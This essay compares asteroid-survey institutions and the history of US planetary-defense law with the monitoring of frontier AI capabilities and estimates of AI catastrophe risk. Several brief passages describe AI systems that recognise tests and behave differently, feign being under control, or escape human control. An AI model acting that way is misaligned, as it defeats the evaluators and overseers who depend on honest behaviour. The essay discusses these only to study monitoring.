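# What planetary defense institutions suggest about building monitoring for AI catastrophe

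## The two hazards and who watches for them

Planetary defense is the work of finding, tracking and assessing asteroids and comets that could strike Earth, warning of impacts, and preparing to deflect an object or limit the damage. NASA, the US space agency, has run such a programme since 1998, and most of the world's searching still depends on US funding. AI capability monitoring, which is newer and much less settled, is the repeated measurement and reporting of what the most advanced AI systems can do, and of the computing power and other inputs that produce them. People who want more of it often point to asteroids as a case in which governments took seriously a rare danger that can sound slightly comic, and built a system to look for it. The comparison helps only if that system works for reasons that could also hold for AI, and those reasons are hard to separate from the fact that asteroids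 and comets are easy to watch.

### What could hit Earth

The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) defines a near-Earth object as an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. Most of these objects will never come near the planet itself. The European Space Agency (ESA) reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets in its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). Of these objects, 2,221 have some calculated chance of hitting Earth, usually a minute one.

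The damage from an impact depends mostly on the object's size. In February 2013, an undetected asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a ten-year plan for American planetary science, puts the energy at nearly 440 kilotons of TNT, about thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the number of injured at more than 1,600. According to Byers and Boley's *Planetary Defence* (2023), flying glass hurt most of them because they had gone to the window to look at the flash. A few hours' notice and advice to stay away from windows would probably have prevented those injuries.

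An object 140 metres across would release more than 60 megatons, more than any nuclear weapon ever tested, and could devastate a region. The expected death toll, averaged over everywhere on Earth it might land, exceeds 10,000, but the actual toll would depend on whether it hit empty ocean or a large city. Estimates of how often such an object arrives differ by a factor of almost three. The National Academies give an average interval of about 20,000 years and Byers and Boley about 30,000, while the rate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) works out to one in roughly 11,000 years. That last figure is based on only three hits among five million simulated objects. One more hit would shorten the interval to about 8,000 years, and one fewer would lengthen it to about 17,000. A 2005 US law set 140 metres as the target size for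 the search.

An asteroid about 1 km across would cause global damage. Dust and soot high in the atmosphere would dim the Sun and cool the planet, and harvests would fail far from the crater. Scientists have to infer these effects from volcanoes, nuclear tests and old impacts, so the models are uncertain. They do have a precedent for a 10 km impact, the asteroid that struck Mexico's Yucatán peninsula 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs. Astronomers think that only four near-Earth asteroids are that large and that they have found all four, according to Toby Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord is an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risks, which are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

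| Diameter | Likely effect | Average time between impacts | Estimated number | Share found | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Explosion in the air, broken glass, injuries | 50–100 years | Millions | Under 1% | National Academies; National Science and Technology Council |
| 140 m | Devastation of a region | 11,000–30,000 years | About 25,000 of this size or larger | About 42% in 2023 | Nugent and colleagues; Byers and Boley; National Science and Technology Council |
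| 1 km | Global cooling and crop failure | About 500,000 years | Up to 1,000 of this size or larger | About 95% | Byers and Boley; National Science and Technology Council |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | About 100 million years | 4 asteroids | Probably all | National Academies; Wiblin and colleagues |

Astronomers know most about the objects that would each do the most damage, partly because they looked for those deliberately and partly because big objects are bright. Small objects are the most likely to hit Earth, and astronomers have found hardly any of them.

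### Who watches the sky

An observation of a new object passes through several hands before it becomes a warning. The main bodies, roughly in the order in which they handle it, are these:

- Survey telescopes photograph the sky night after night and pick up objects that move against the stars. NASA pays for the two most productive, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii.
- The Minor Planet Center, at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in Massachusetts, collects observations from the whole world, confirms and designates new objects, and publishes their positions.
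- Two orbit-computing centres, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California and ESA's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, calculate precise orbits from those observations and work out each object's chance of hitting Earth.
- NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which dates from 2016, oversees the American search and the related space missions, and coordinates the US agencies that would have to act on a threat.
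- The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and individual astronomers, and would pass news of a threat to governments, as it did in January 2025 for an asteroid with the name 2024 YR4.
- The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to work out which missions could inspect or deflect a threatening object.

These are mostly small technical offices, and none of them can order an evacuation or launch a spacecraft on its own authority. NASA (2023) calls IAWN and SMPAG the main international technical bodies for planning a response, but governments would decide whether to respond.

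### Who watches AI

The basic tool for monitoring AI is the capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do, especially in dangerous areas such as weapons, cyberattack or acting without oversight. An evaluator might ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure that normally takes a trained virologist, or have it attack a simulated company network and see how far it gets. Monitoring means repeating these tests on each new generation of models and reporting the results.

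Three groups monitor AI for hazards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, test their own models and publish part of what they find. Government evaluation bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test advanced models, usually with the developer's cooperation. Independent testers use publicly available models and any further access that developers grant. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own.

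The monitoring is meant to warn of AI catastrophe, which here means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the possible causes into four groups. People might use AI deliberately to do great harm, for instance by making a pathogen. Competition might push companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. An organisation might have an accident, such as a leak or theft of a dangerous model. AI systems might also pursue goals that nobody intended and escape control.

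Capability tests are more useful for assessing some of these causes than others. They can show whether a model would be of real help to someone making a weapon, or whether it has the skills to evade its operators. They reveal very little about how hard a company is racing its rivals or how careless its security is. Those causes depend on how people behave and would need some other kind of inspection.

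Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case that shows why evaluators search for dangerous abilities. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including known ones such as the nerve agent VX. Nobody using the system to design medicines would have noticed this ability.

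Even a good capability evaluation is like learning an asteroid's size without its orbit. It doesn't provide the equivalent of an impact probability, the calculated chance that a known object hits Earth on a given date. How much harm follows also depends on who gets the model, what safeguards surround it and what the model tends to do when it has the chance.

### What makes a hazard legible

A hazard is legible if outsiders can observe, count and measure it from physical evidence, without the consent of whoever controls it. Asteroids fit this description so well that it is easy to overlook that at least five separate pieces of good fortune are involved.

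Past impacts give a base rate, a frequency from which to estimate the chance of the next one. Geologists have confirmed almost 200 impact craters, and astronomers can count the objects still in orbit. Estimates have been fairly steady. Nugent and colleagues compare their own yearly figure of about 9 in 100,000 for objects above 140 metres with a 1958 figure of 4.6 in 100,000. They conclude that the objects still missing are probably "known unknowns" on orbits like those of the objects already found, though objects from other stars may be an exception. AI has no comparable record, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Ord argues from humanity's survival for some 2,000 centuries that the total risk of extinction from natural causes must be low, but that survival has no bearing on the risk from a technology a few decades old.

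Anyone with a telescope can observe asteroids without permission, and observations from countries such as Spain and India feed the same network. The view is imperfect. The Sun's glare can hide asteroids that approach from its direction, and in July 2019 astronomers found one between 57 and 130 metres wide only a day before it passed closer than the Moon. That was a problem of viewing geometry, which better telescopes can overcome. Outsiders have less access to the most capable AI models, which run on machines that their developers control. An outsider can question a released model, but learns about its training, or about a model still inside the company, only what the company chooses to share or what a few recent laws require it to disclose.

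Asteroids also follow known laws, so a measurement stays valid. Once astronomers have detected one, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, it takes only "high school physics" to calculate when it would arrive. He was simplifying a little. Sunlight warms a rotating asteroid unevenly, and both the heat it gives off and the gravity of the planets alter its path. For these reasons, Byers and Boley give about a century as the usual limit for accurate predictions of impact risk. Old observations remain useful, though, and each new one makes the calculated orbit more precise, according to *Asteroid Watch*, a public page of NASA JPL, the laboratory that computes the orbits. A test result for an AI model can go out of date within months, because the developer releases a successor or users find that the same model does much better with new tools or more time to work.

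Nobody profits from an asteroid on course for Earth. The closest exception is military, because a country that can push an asteroid away from Earth might push one towards it, a fear the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in the 1990s. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives good reasons to discount this fear. Such a weapon works only once, can take months to arrive, is hard to conceal, and gives the intended victim time to deflect it. AI, by contrast, is enormously profitable, and the profit comes from the same capabilities that worry evaluators. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to engineers who want to fix them and to thieves who want to exploit them.

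Finally, asteroids do not react to being watched. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which gives the pedestrian a chance to act but does not alter the traffic. By contrast, monitoring AI can change how developers and models behave. A developer that knows which test will count can train for it, or hold back results that would invite regulation. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Hendrycks and colleagues include this kind of deception, in which a system appears to be under control when it is not, among the ways people could lose control of AI.

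### Why people compare them anyway

Even so, people look to asteroids when thinking about AI, mainly because there are so few examples of success. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets", a line that Founders Pledge quotes with approval. MacAskill (2022), in *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, an essay for Big Think, makes a similar case for Spaceguard, the search for the largest objects. Most scientists did not take the danger seriously even after the first proposal, in 1980, that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Yet by 1998 Congress had told NASA to look for asteroids. That change within eighteen years offers some encouragement to people who are told that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction.

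Ord's judgement only ranks asteroids against other risks, though, and those are handled poorly. It applies best to finding large asteroids. Fewer than half of the objects above 140 metres have been found, comets are harder to see coming, and no proposed deflection method would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. The risk was also small to begin with. Ord put the chance of a 10 km asteroid striking in an average century at about one in 1.5 million. For AI he estimated one in ten over the next hundred years, based on an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of the future. The AI estimate is a personal judgement with no base rate behind it, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the asteroid risk is still much smaller.

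When Koehler asked whether the lessons might transfer to other risks, Ord replied that he was "not that optimistic" and attributed part of the success to luck. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994 while telescopes around the world were pointed at it, and two popular films about impacts came out in 1998. Wiblin suggested it also helped that the search was cheap enough for one country to take on alone, and that a rock hitting Earth is too simple a mechanism for anyone to deny.

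The main worry about the comparison is that the people who make AI systems want them. An astronomer who reports a dangerous asteroid has no opponent, but an evaluator who reports a dangerous capability is describing something that a company spent a lot of money to create, that its customers may be eager to buy, and that a competitor may build anyway. Human involvement is also an advantage, because people can decide to stop a training run. But AI monitors need cooperation from, or legal power over, the same organisations whose plans their findings might upset.

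## Estimating the risk before anyone has searched

In 1992 nobody knew whether a large asteroid was on course for Earth. Astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and had found fewer than one in ten of those about 1 km across (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, *The Impact Hazard*, 1993). They could still estimate the risk, because they could work out the average rate of impacts without knowing where any particular asteroid was. They multiplied the frequency of impacts of each size by the number of people each would kill, which gave an expected number of deaths per year. This estimate helped to justify a search, which then lowered the estimate. We have no such frequencies for AI catastrophes, and it is much less clear what would lower estimates of their risk.

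### From craters to expected deaths

Water and plate tectonics have destroyed most of Earth's craters, so the Moon's craters, which last much longer, are a better record of past impacts. Geologists have dated the Moon's dark lava plains from rock samples, so they can count the craters of each size there and calculate the average rate of impacts over the past 3 billion years.

Telescopes provide a second estimate. Astronomers estimate how many asteroids exist from the ones they have found, then calculate how often objects on such orbits hit Earth. This method was less certain than the first, partly because telescopes measure brightness rather than size. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains that astronomers have to convert brightness into size by making assumptions about the average asteroid. A small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one.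 For objects more than 100 metres across, though, the telescope counts agreed well with the lunar craters.

The next step is to turn size into deaths. An asteroid that hits at 20 km per second carries about fifty times as much energy as the same mass of TNT. To estimate what such an explosion would destroy, Morrison and colleagues used the Tunguska event of 1908, when an object exploded over Siberia with an energy of 10 to 20 megatons and flattened about 1,000 square kilometres of forest. The area of destruction grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power. If Y is the energy in megatons, and an average hectare of land has 0.2 people on it, then:

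expected deaths = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

This comes to about 14,000 for a repeat of Tunguska, averaged over many harmless explosions above empty country and a very rare one above a city. It rises to 20 million for a million-megaton impact by a stony asteroid about 2 km across.

The formula covers only the blast. A large enough impact would also cause crop failures worldwide, and few countries store a year's worth of food. Morrison and colleagues put the deaths from such an impact at 1.5 billion, 75 times the toll from the blast alone. That figure came from their definition of a global catastrophe, an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and not from a calculation. They estimated that such an impact would take 500,000 megatons of energy, but they thought the true threshold could be ten times higher or lower, which put the diameter between just under 1 km and just under 4 km.

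### The 1992 Spaceguard report

Much of this analysis came from NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the 1992 report of a workshop that Morrison chaired after a request from Congress. Its summary places the threshold for global catastrophe at a diameter between 1 and 2 km. The chapter on risk, *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, more tentatively suggests a threshold near 2 km, almost certainly between 0.5 and 5 km. It assumes one such impact every 500,000 years, though the true rate might be twice as high or a tenth as high. It also compares this impact with a Tunguska-scale explosion.

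| | Global catastrophe | Tunguska-scale explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between impacts | 500,000 years | 300 years |
| Share of humanity killed, on average | One quarter | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly chance of death for one person | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Average deaths per year | 2,500 | 150 |

Explosions like Tunguska happen more than a thousand times as often as impacts that cause a global catastrophe, but over the long run they kill far fewer people. Because US urban areas are such small targets, the chapter estimates that one of these explosions will occur over them only once in a million years, less often than a global catastrophe. This is why the report recommended looking for the large asteroids first.

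Chapman and Morrison took the argument to a wider scientific audience in a 1994 paper in *Nature*. According to *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball's newspaper article about the paper, they estimated that a person is about as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. They expected an impact that kills 100 people about once a century, and one that kills 1.5 billion about once every 500,000 years. Their earlier chapter with Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000. That risk could range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, depending on where the threshold for global catastrophe lies.

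A yearly average is an odd way to describe deaths from an event that has never happened in recorded history, because the actual number in almost every year is zero. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, concedes that the average is meaningless to most people, who would rather know when and where the next impact will happen. Astronomers could learn that only by finding the asteroids one at a time and calculating each orbit, not from better statistics.

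The 1992 report proposed six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 metres wide, spread over both hemispheres, that would together cover about a seventh of the sky each month. At the time, astronomers were discovering several Earth-crossing asteroids a month. At that rate, finding even the large ones would take more than a century. NASA expected the network to cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. It expected the telescopes to discover as many as a thousand asteroids a month, and to identify over 90% of the threatening ones above 1 km within twenty years.

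### How a search lowers the risk

Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once in 200 million years on average, so that the risk in any one year is 1 in 200 million. Suppose also that each of these asteroids is equally likely to be the next to hit. Astronomers find a share C of them, calculate their orbits, and establish that none will hit Earth in the next century. Any risk in that century must then come from the asteroids they have not found:

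remaining risk = (1 − C) × original risk

If C is 98.7%, only 1.3% of the original risk remains, and the yearly figure falls to about 1 in 15 billion.

Searching for asteroids changes the estimated risk of an impact without moving any of them. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, writes that "we are safer" as astronomers rule out the large asteroids, but only people's knowledge has changed. If an undiscovered asteroid was going to hit Earth next year, it still is. The search could also have raised the estimate. If astronomers had found an asteroid that was certain to hit Earth, the estimated risk would have gone from a tiny fraction to 100%, and they would have had some years to do something about it.

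The formula is approximate. It assumes that the missing asteroids resemble the ones already found, and C is an estimate because the number of undiscovered asteroids is unknown. Late in a search, small errors in C matter a lot. If astronomers had found 97.4% of the asteroids in the example instead of 98.7%, the remaining risk would be twice as high.

Figures from the asteroid search fit the formula fairly well. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hits in the next century at 1 in 5,000 before the search and 1 in 120,000 after it. The formula would produce this 24-fold drop if C were about 96%, which is close to the share astronomers had found, just over 95%. For asteroids of 10 km or more, the search lowered Ord's estimate from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. Newberry adds that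 if the best population models are right, astronomers have already found every asteroid above 1 km. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the possibility that the models are wrong.

Expected deaths also fell, partly because of the search. By 2004 scientists had cut the estimate from about 3,000 deaths a year to about 1,000, because they now thought that there were fewer large asteroids and that it would take a somewhat bigger one to cause a global catastrophe. By 2010, with nearly 85% of the objects above 1 km found, the National Research Council put the estimate at 91 deaths a year (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2013). Most of this second drop came from finding asteroids, and some came from a lower estimate of the danger from mid-sized ones.

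### Putting a number on AI catastrophe

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask people for their judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

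The study divided AI risks into 24 kinds, including loss of privacy, unemployment and systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five possible levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

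These figures are less alarming than they sound because the definition of catastrophe is so broad. It includes a loss of $100 billion, which would be serious but far less so than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. An expert who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of financial damage. In a pilot, the researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but they raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. Adding the 18 risks together would also be a mistake because they overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

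The panel may be biased towards worry, because some of the experts put themselves forward and only a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Specialists in AI risk are also not necessarily good forecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with strong forecasting records did. The answers also date from late 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

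Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. Some of the gap must come from that definition, which requires 800 times as many deaths, but nobody can say how much. The top of the tournament range is 35 times the bottom. Chapman, Morrison and Slovic's figures for the lifetime risk from asteroids varied almost as widely, by a factor of 20, but they could trace the spread to one physical question, the size of impact that would ruin harvests worldwide. The disagreement over AI is harder to trace and includes whether the feared chain of events could happen at all.

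Asteroid impacts are a low-probability, high-consequence risk. Before the search, the chance of a globally catastrophic impact in any five years was about 1 in 100,000. People often describe AI catastrophe in the same terms, but anyone who accepts one of the Delphi or tournament estimates should not call the AI risk low by asteroid standards. The Delphi figures are more than ten thousand times higher, though for much smaller disasters, and even the lowest tournament figure is several times higher than the asteroid risk over the same number of years. Many sceptics reject all of these estimates, usually because they find the arguments weak and seldom because they have calculated a smaller number, so it would be more accurate to call the risk unknown than low.

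### How to judge a risk nobody can measure

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harm that AI was already doing. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treats this editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* as an example of a common mistake about risk. He holds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

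Price therefore puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger from AI, because the worst mistake would be to dismiss a danger that turned out to be real. Criminal courts likewise put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Anyone dismissing the danger has to ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that chance is small enough given the stakes. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, an expert who is 99% sure that AI could never cause human extinction is nowhere near sure enough to dismiss the danger.

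One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophe. Price responds with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that cold weather might make them fail, but managers overruled them. There were no large statistical trials to settle the matter. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Price argues that people who make decisions about safety usually have to work with rough judgements like these, and that doing nothing while waiting for better ones is also a decision.

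A harder objection to Price's principle is that if a big enough disaster deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone can hold up any project by imagining a terrible enough result. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and some of those people are leading scientists in the field.

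That is a good answer to someone who says that the worry comes from cranks, but it doesn't settle the main dispute. The claim that the probabilities are large rests on the judgment of certain experts, and Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. The principle also applies to arguments against delaying AI. If someone claims that advanced AI would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, that claim would deserve a hearing too, because delay might then be the disastrous mistake.

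Price's argument is therefore much better at showing that a danger deserves investigation than at showing how much people should give up to avoid it. The Spaceguard Survey, the 1992 asteroid report, had an easier task because it requested six telescopes, and an estimate of 2,500 deaths a year gave governments a rough idea of how much protection was worth. Monitoring AI is also a fairly modest request, and Price's principle is enough to support it. A long halt to AI development would require people to give up far more and would need a stronger argument.

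### Why a clean AI test does not retire the risk

Scientists sometimes say that an asteroid survey "retires" risk. Capability evaluations do not reduce the remaining risk in the same way with each model that passes, because the survey formula depends on a population that hardly changes. New asteroids do drift in from the asteroid belt, but Chapman notes that a near-Earth asteroid typically stays in such an orbit for a few million years, so the population is almost fixed over the decades that a survey takes.

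AI developers keep releasing new models. Suppose evaluators tested every existing model and found no dangerous abilities. C would be 100%, and the formula would give a remaining risk of zero, which is wrong because several companies are already training the next models. Astronomers can assume that the asteroids they haven't found resemble the ones they have, but evaluators can't assume that the next model will resemble those they have tested, because its developer is trying to make it more capable than all of them.

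A clean result is still some evidence that one model, with the tools and safeguards used in the test, would be of little help to someone making a weapon. A series of results can also show how quickly models are approaching the point at which they would help. Astronomers lowered the estimate of asteroid risk just by searching, but these findings reduce the danger from AI only if somebody acts on them. In the Delphi study, the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

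Long-period comets are a little more like AI than asteroids are. They spend most of their time far beyond the planets, and one that nobody has ever seen can appear at any time. The 1992 report expected about a year's warning of a comet on course for Earth, and concluded that astronomers would have to keep watching for comets however many asteroids they had found. In 2004 Chapman estimated that comets made up only about 1% of the total impact risk, so a survey of asteroids could address nearly all of it. With AI, by contrast, most of the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet.

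## How searching for asteroids became a legal duty

An estimate of 2,500 deaths a year from asteroids did not oblige anyone to look for them. Congress asked for a study in 1990, but it was 2005 before it passed a law specifying what size of asteroid NASA had to find, what share of them, and by when. NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin, but anyone can look up how far behind it is. The government offices that test AI have no comparable target, so nobody can check their progress in the same way.

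### From the dinosaurs to a ten-year goal

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed in the journal *Science* that an asteroid about 10 km across had ended the age of the dinosaurs. They had found far more iridium than they expected in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is scarce in Earth's crust but fairly common in asteroids. The paper gave scientists a reason to ask what a large impact would do to the whole planet, and NASA held a workshop on the question in Colorado the next year, but the law did not change for the rest of the decade.

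In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers discovered it, as 1989 FC (later named Asclepius), nine days afterwards. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society of aerospace engineers, used the near miss to press Congress for action. According to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, this led Congress to direct NASA in 1990 to study how to find threatening asteroids and how to stop one. The resulting Spaceguard report of 1992 recommended building six telescopes, but Congress had not committed to acting on the findings, and the telescopes were never built.

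In July 1994 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and threw up plumes 3,000 km high. The collision gave "significant impetus" to NASA's search programme, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history by NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast. That same year the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the threatening comets and asteroids above 1 km within ten years, "to the extent practicable". In 1995 a NASA working group proposed a plan to find 60 to 70% of them in a decade. In 1998 Congress went further and asked for at least 90% in ten years. Astronomers then knew of about 200 such asteroids, roughly 20% of the total, according to Paul Chodas of NASA's orbit-computing centre (cited in Astronomy, 2025).

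Estimates of how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe were so uncertain that a team of specialists cautiously chose 1 km, at the low end of the range.

NASA reached the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids above 1 km at the end of 2010, two years late. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers have now found 874 of these asteroids and have about 50 left to find. NASA had no money for a purpose-built network, so it refitted old telescopes that other astronomers hardly used. It also drew on LINEAR, a project that adapted military equipment built for watching satellites and made more than half of all discoveries of near-Earth asteroids between 1998 and 2004. Existing equipment was therefore enough to very nearly meet Congress's ambitious goal on time.

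### The 2005 Act

In October 2002 Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told a House hearing that it would be premature to extend the search to smaller objects. He added that NASA should not take part in any extended search from the ground, because it was primarily an agency for space missions. The House Committee on Science's report on the bill that followed, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), summarises his testimony. But in 2003 a team that NASA had appointed recommended searching for all objects down to 140 metres.

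Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, introduced a bill in June 2004 that did not pass, and he tried again in March 2005. Both bills were named after George E. Brown Jr., a California Democrat who had chaired the science committee when it made its 1994 request and who died in 1999. The committee approved the second bill by voice vote, at a meeting held mainly to consider a bill about the agency that runs the weather service. The committee's version covered objects down to 100 metres, authorised $20 million for each of two years and required a report every year for five years. The version that became law that December, as one section of a much larger NASA act, covered objects down to 140 metres, required two reports and authorised no money.

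The legal text, in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), is short, and most of it is easy to check. It covers any asteroid or comet at least 140 metres across whose orbit brings it closer to the Sun than 1.3 times Earth's distance. The duty falls on the head of NASA, so Congress knows whom to summon if the work falls behind. The deadline was 30 December 2020, fifteen years after enactment.

The share of objects found is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how many exist. NASA must aim to find 90% of the objects "based on statistically predicted populations", and a team it appointed in late 2015 put the total at about 25,000. If the team had settled on 20,000, the same discoveries would make up a larger share of the total, and NASA would appear closer to finishing without having found anything more. Relying on an estimate is tolerable because astronomers outside NASA can check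 it.

The law is also less strict than people who cite it tend to suggest. NASA "shall" run the survey, but reaching 90% is only "the goal", and there is no penalty for missing it. Congress asked for one report within a year, with options and a proposed budget, and another in the fifth year. It scheduled no further progress reports until 2017, when it amended the law to require them annually, so for much of the time NASA was falling behind, it had no fixed date for reporting this to Congress.

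The worst omission was funding. The National Research Council found that, by 2009, no administration had requested new funds for the 140-metre search and Congress had not provided any. NASA was paying for it with money from other programmes. Eleven years before the deadline, the Council concluded that existing surveys could not meet the goal.

NASA is still well short of 90%. The House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a briefing for a hearing on planetary defense, puts the share of objects found by late 2024 at about 44%. The share was about 45% in April 2025 and about the same that August, when NASA counted 11,373 found and estimated that 14,000 remained. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that the agency had located about 40% of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). She was probably rounding, since the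 catalogue does not shrink. The share was about 42% in 2023, so at the recent pace NASA would reach 90% around 2060. Better telescopes should shorten the wait, but ESA reports a few hundred fewer discoveries of all sizes so far in 2026 than at the same point in 2025.

A series of audits by the NASA Office of Inspector General, including *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), suggests that a target can be useful even without funding. By the first audit, in 2014, NASA had rapidly expanded its search programme, and the Office of Inspector General attributes the expansion to the 2005 mandate. The target also gave critics a number against which to judge NASA. At the 2025 hearing, the first question on the committee's list was how much progress NASA had made towards the target.

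### The giggle factor

People who worked on asteroid impacts used to talk about the "giggle factor". An asteroid ending the world sounded like a film plot, and officials did not want to be seen taking it seriously. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* dates the change in attitude to 1994, when a comet hit Jupiter. "We had solid evidence that impacts occur," said Linda Billings, a NASA consultant who watched the collision from the Naval Observatory in Washington.

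Other factors besides the collision helped build support for a search. Astronomers had already estimated deaths per year from impacts, which let them discuss the risk in the same terms as floods or plane crashes. Soon after the collision, US Air Force officials published two reports that treated impacts as a national security problem. The first coined the term "planetary defense", and Lindley Johnson, who co-wrote it, later ran NASA's search. At the 2002 hearing, Pete Worden, an Air Force general, gave a reason to care that did not depend on a rare catastrophe. He testified that small asteroids explode in the atmosphere about once a month and that a government could mistake one for a nuclear attack. Brown and Rohrabacher, from opposite parties, kept the subject before Congress.

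This history supports only a weaker version of the popular lesson that legislatures need a frightening but harmless demonstration of a danger before they act. The 1989 near miss led to a study and the Jupiter impacts led to a request for a plan, but a numerical goal took another four years. The 2005 Act, which set the most demanding target, followed an expert report and two attempts by one congressman. The committee mentioned press accounts of asteroids passing close to Earth, but it named no single event as its reason for acting. Astronomers have seen ten more objects hit Jupiter since 1994, and Congress has not set a new target after any of them.

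The Jupiter impacts seem to have sped up an existing proposal. The Spaceguard report had been available for two years and specified what size of object to look for and how to look. Without it, the committee would have had nothing specific to ask for after the impacts. This interpretation rests on a few events in one country, though, and nobody knows what Congress would have done in 1998 if the comet had missed Jupiter.

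The 2013 Chelyabinsk explosion is the obvious comparison, because it did hurt people. It blew out windows across 200 square miles and caused about $33 million of damage. Research on deflecting asteroids at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, had been modest before the explosion and grew quickly afterward. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) connects that step with the explosion and with a growing concern about impacts. Congress added the annual reports in 2017 and wrote the office into law in 2022.

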